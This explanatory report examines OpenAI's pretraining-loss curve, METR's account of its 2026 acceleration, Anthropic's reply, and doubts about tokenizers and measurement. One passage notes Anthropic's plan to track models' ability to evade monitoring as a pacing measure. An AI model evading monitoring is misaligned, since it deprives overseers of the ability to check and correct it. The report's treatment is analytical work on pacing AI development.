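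Pretraining loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released nearly three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger and had a lower loss. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and long reasoning. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

### The faster fall since February 2026

Two days later, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two connected straight lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. The second line is based on only a handful of models. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how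 the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

The loss would take about eight months to fall from 0.80 to 0.69 at the newer rate, and five years at the older rate. The newer rate cannot last, because it would bring the loss to zero in about five years, and no model can predict code perfectly.

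Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead. Suppose that training computation C grows by the same factor every year and that

loss = E + k × C^(−a)

where E is the floor and k and a are constants. Each year, the part of the loss above the floor then shrinks by the same percentage, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. With no floor, the 2020 exponent of 0.050 and fivefold growth in computation, a loss of 0.91 would fall by 0.070 in the first year, 0.065 in the second and 0.060 in the third.

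The same formula gives the extra computation that each of OpenAI's two rates would require if nothing else changed. The last column uses an invented floor of 0.6 and an exponent of 0.18, which follows from the refitted Chinchilla constants:

| Fall in one year, from a loss of 0.90 | Computation needed, no floor | Computation needed, floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | 1.6 times as much | 1.5 times as much |
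| 0.156 | 45 times as much | 60 times as much |

These figures are rough because both exponents come from web text, not code. But the computation used to train the largest language models has grown only about fivefold a year since 2020. Unless OpenAI suddenly increased its training computation by far more than that, something else must also have lowered the loss, such as better training methods or better training text.

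AI may have helped find better methods. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which covers only Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

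In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's sudden change, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all that research together and use computing capacity that it had not yet put into a large pretraining run. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three to four months.

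gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but criticizes METR for leaving it out. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the fall in loss should slow once it has used up the backlog of research and spare chips. If AI is speeding up the research, the fast rate could last longer. A few more models would help to tell them apart.

Anthropic's data partly support the catch-up explanation. In an update to its analysis, METR wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI had more catching up to do, since Techkoll reports that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. Catching up would not explain why Anthropic's loss would also fall faster.

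### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss also isolates the effect of pretraining, since reinforcement learning comes later.

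The same property is a drawback in a measure of overall progress. Anthropic compared loss with AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Kaplan's figures, as reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, include four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
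| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss to three decimal places, which fits the AI Futures Project's guess that OpenAI built o1 by giving GPT-4o reasoning training. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew from its API within five months, had the lowest loss of the four but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

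Kaplan saw two other problems with using loss as a limit. Developers can change the number by changing how they train the model or format the test, and a cap would give them a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers could use the time under a cap to find better training methods.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives an extreme example of how a developer could game the loss. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's loss is infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

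Kaplan wanted to share several measures with other developers instead of one. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, likewise thought that a limit on loss would be useful, but less so than other ways to slow development. They note that Pachocki himself had listed as weaknesses that the proposal neglects progress outside pretraining, that companies are hard to compare and that the floor on loss is unknown.

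### Why loss and ability scores disagree

Pretraining loss and measured ability began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that three of four measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Those models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as models without long reasoning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that time. When it began to fall quickly in 2026, neither ECI nor METR's capability index, MCI, showed a matching change in trend.

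Differences in scale cannot explain this. If ability depended smoothly on loss alone, a sharp bend in one would produce a bend in the other on the same date. Something other than loss must also affect ability, and its contribution must have changed over time.

In a research note of December 5, 2026, three METR researchers suggested that this other factor is how well a model uses extra output tokens. A model that has learned to reason over thousands of tokens can score much higher on benchmarks even if it predicts each token no better than before. Techkoll summarizes the argument: OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they owed to better prediction and how much to better use of long answers, and both indices let models write as much as they need. An invented example illustrates how the two sources could produce a steady total:

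| Period | Points a year from lower loss | Points a year from better use of tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 2026 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

In this example, the index rises at the same rate throughout, although its main source has changed. METR described the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. It is slightly supported by results on WeirdML, one of Epoch AI's four measures, where progress did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML is a set of programming tasks that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, so they have less room to make up for weak predictions with long work. Epoch AI cautions that it has only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, and that reasoning training had not focused on such tasks.

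A better check would be to score the same models with a strict limit on output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, the scores of OpenAI's models under such a limit should have stayed nearly flat until early 2026 and risen quickly since.

An index of the best model from any company can also hide a change at one company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the ECI trend for the best models roughly doubled in slope in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's trend did not speed up until late 2025, and then by a similar factor. The writer suspects this happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI, not because AI had newly begun to speed up research. This is an alternative to METR's explanation of Anthropic's progress. If it is right, 2026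 is also a poor year to look for the effect of OpenAI's falling loss in the industry trend.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress happens without any change in loss. The study covers 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It fits a formula of the form

ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

where a, b and c are constants. The constant c is the yearly gain for models whose base versions have equal losses. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the gain would have happened with loss held constant. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores.

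By this estimate, lower loss accompanied a little under half of the progress. That is much more than the Claude Sonnet and o3 comparisons suggest, perhaps because Anthropic chose pairs that illustrate the effect of reinforcement learning. Ivanov was unsure whether the result holds for closed models, especially if a limit on loss pushed developers to put all their effort into post-training and longer answers.

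### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI acknowledged that its test set is small. This affects the exact losses more than the trend, because every model predicted the same code and an unusually hard file would raise all their losses. But a small sample of one company's code may not represent code in general, let alone other text.

Changes in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could distort the curve more. Suppose the negative log probabilities of a file's tokens add up to 900. If the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If another tokenizer splits it into 1,200 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 900 but the loss is 0.75. That difference of 0.15 is larger than the fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.80.

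OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, increasing the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer produced 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.877 with the old one. An uncorrected curve would then understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with later progress. The tokenizer change could not explain a fall in loss among models that share a tokenizer.

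The same problem prevents comparisons between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which by itself lowers its models' loss per token. Anthropic also measures loss on its own code. Only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, and only roughly, because the same improvement in prediction lowers the loss per token by less when the text has more tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the difference in tokenizers.

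The philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artifact. One reason is that developers have put more code into training, so newer models may have improved more on code than on other text. Ivanov tested this on open models with three mixtures of recent web pages, code and miscellaneous documents, and normalized the results for differences between tokenizers. The trend in ability at a given loss was nearly the same for all three mixtures. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because OpenAI's training text may have changed more than that of the open models.

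### Model size, price and access

Both curves plot loss against dates, so they do not show whether a lower loss came from more parameters, which raise the running cost, or from more training text or better methods, which need not. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model. If GPT-5.5 is smaller, OpenAI learned to reach a similar loss at a lower running cost, as advocates of small models would expect. If the two are about the same size, OpenAI did not lower the running cost this way.

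The curve also can't be used to check the scaling laws, because it doesn't show how much computation each model took to train. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training computation. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. With the 2020 exponent and no floor, a drop of that size would take about twice the computation. OpenAI had suggested that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much, which should have lowered the loss to about 0.81 instead of 0.876. The run may have used less computation than OpenAI implied, or loss on code may fall more slowly than the 2020 law predicts. With the computation for all 13 models, anyone could fit a new exponent and find out.

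A model's price is a poor guide to its size. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is much stronger than GPT-4.5 but costs a third as much per output token. Without parameter counts, customers cannot know how much of the saving comes from a smaller model, better hardware or a lower markup.

Access to the newest large models has depended on safety as well as cost. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic offered Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI's curve ends with an internal model that has an even lower loss and that customers cannot use. A strong model's small share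 of use may therefore reflect the developer's restrictions as well as buyers' reluctance to pay.

A restricted or expensive model can still be used to improve cheaper ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores with separate trends for the Mythos models and the smaller Opus models. The Opus trend rose by about 35 points a year and the Mythos trend by 27 to 29, so the gap narrowed by about 7 points a year. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have been distilling Mythos into Opus, but thinks this is only part of the explanation, because Opus 5.5 already scored close to the Mythos trend.
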